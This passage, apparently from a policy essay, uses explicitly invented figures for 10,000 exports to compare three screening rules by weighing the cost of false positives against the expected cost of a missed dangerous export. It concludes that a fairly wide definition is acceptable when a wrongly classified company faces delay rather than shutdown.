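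The invented figures for the 10,000 exports put these costs on the same scale. Moving from "M and U" to "M and not E" stops 24 more dangerous exports and catches 148 more harmless ones, or about six harmless exports for each dangerous one. Moving from there to "M or U" stops another 20 dangerous exports but catches about 1,240 more harmless ones, or about 62 for each dangerous one. If a false positive costs $100,000 in delay and legal fees, stopping one more dangerous export costs about $600,000 in the first move and $6.2 million in the second.

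Suppose one missed export in 1,000 leads to a $1 billion catastrophe. A miss then costs $1 million on average, so the exemption rule is worth its cost but "M or U" is not. If one in 100 does, a miss costs $10 million on average and even "M or U" is worth its cost. Nobody knows the true probability, so reasonable officials could choose either rule.

The answer changes if a false positive means a shutdown instead of a delay. At $49 million each, six false positives cost about $300 million, far more than the average miss in either example. Rasser's title calls for something between inaction and a shutdown, and the arithmetic supports that. A government can accept a fairly wide definition if a wrongly classified company faces a few weeks of questions while its existing customers keep their access.
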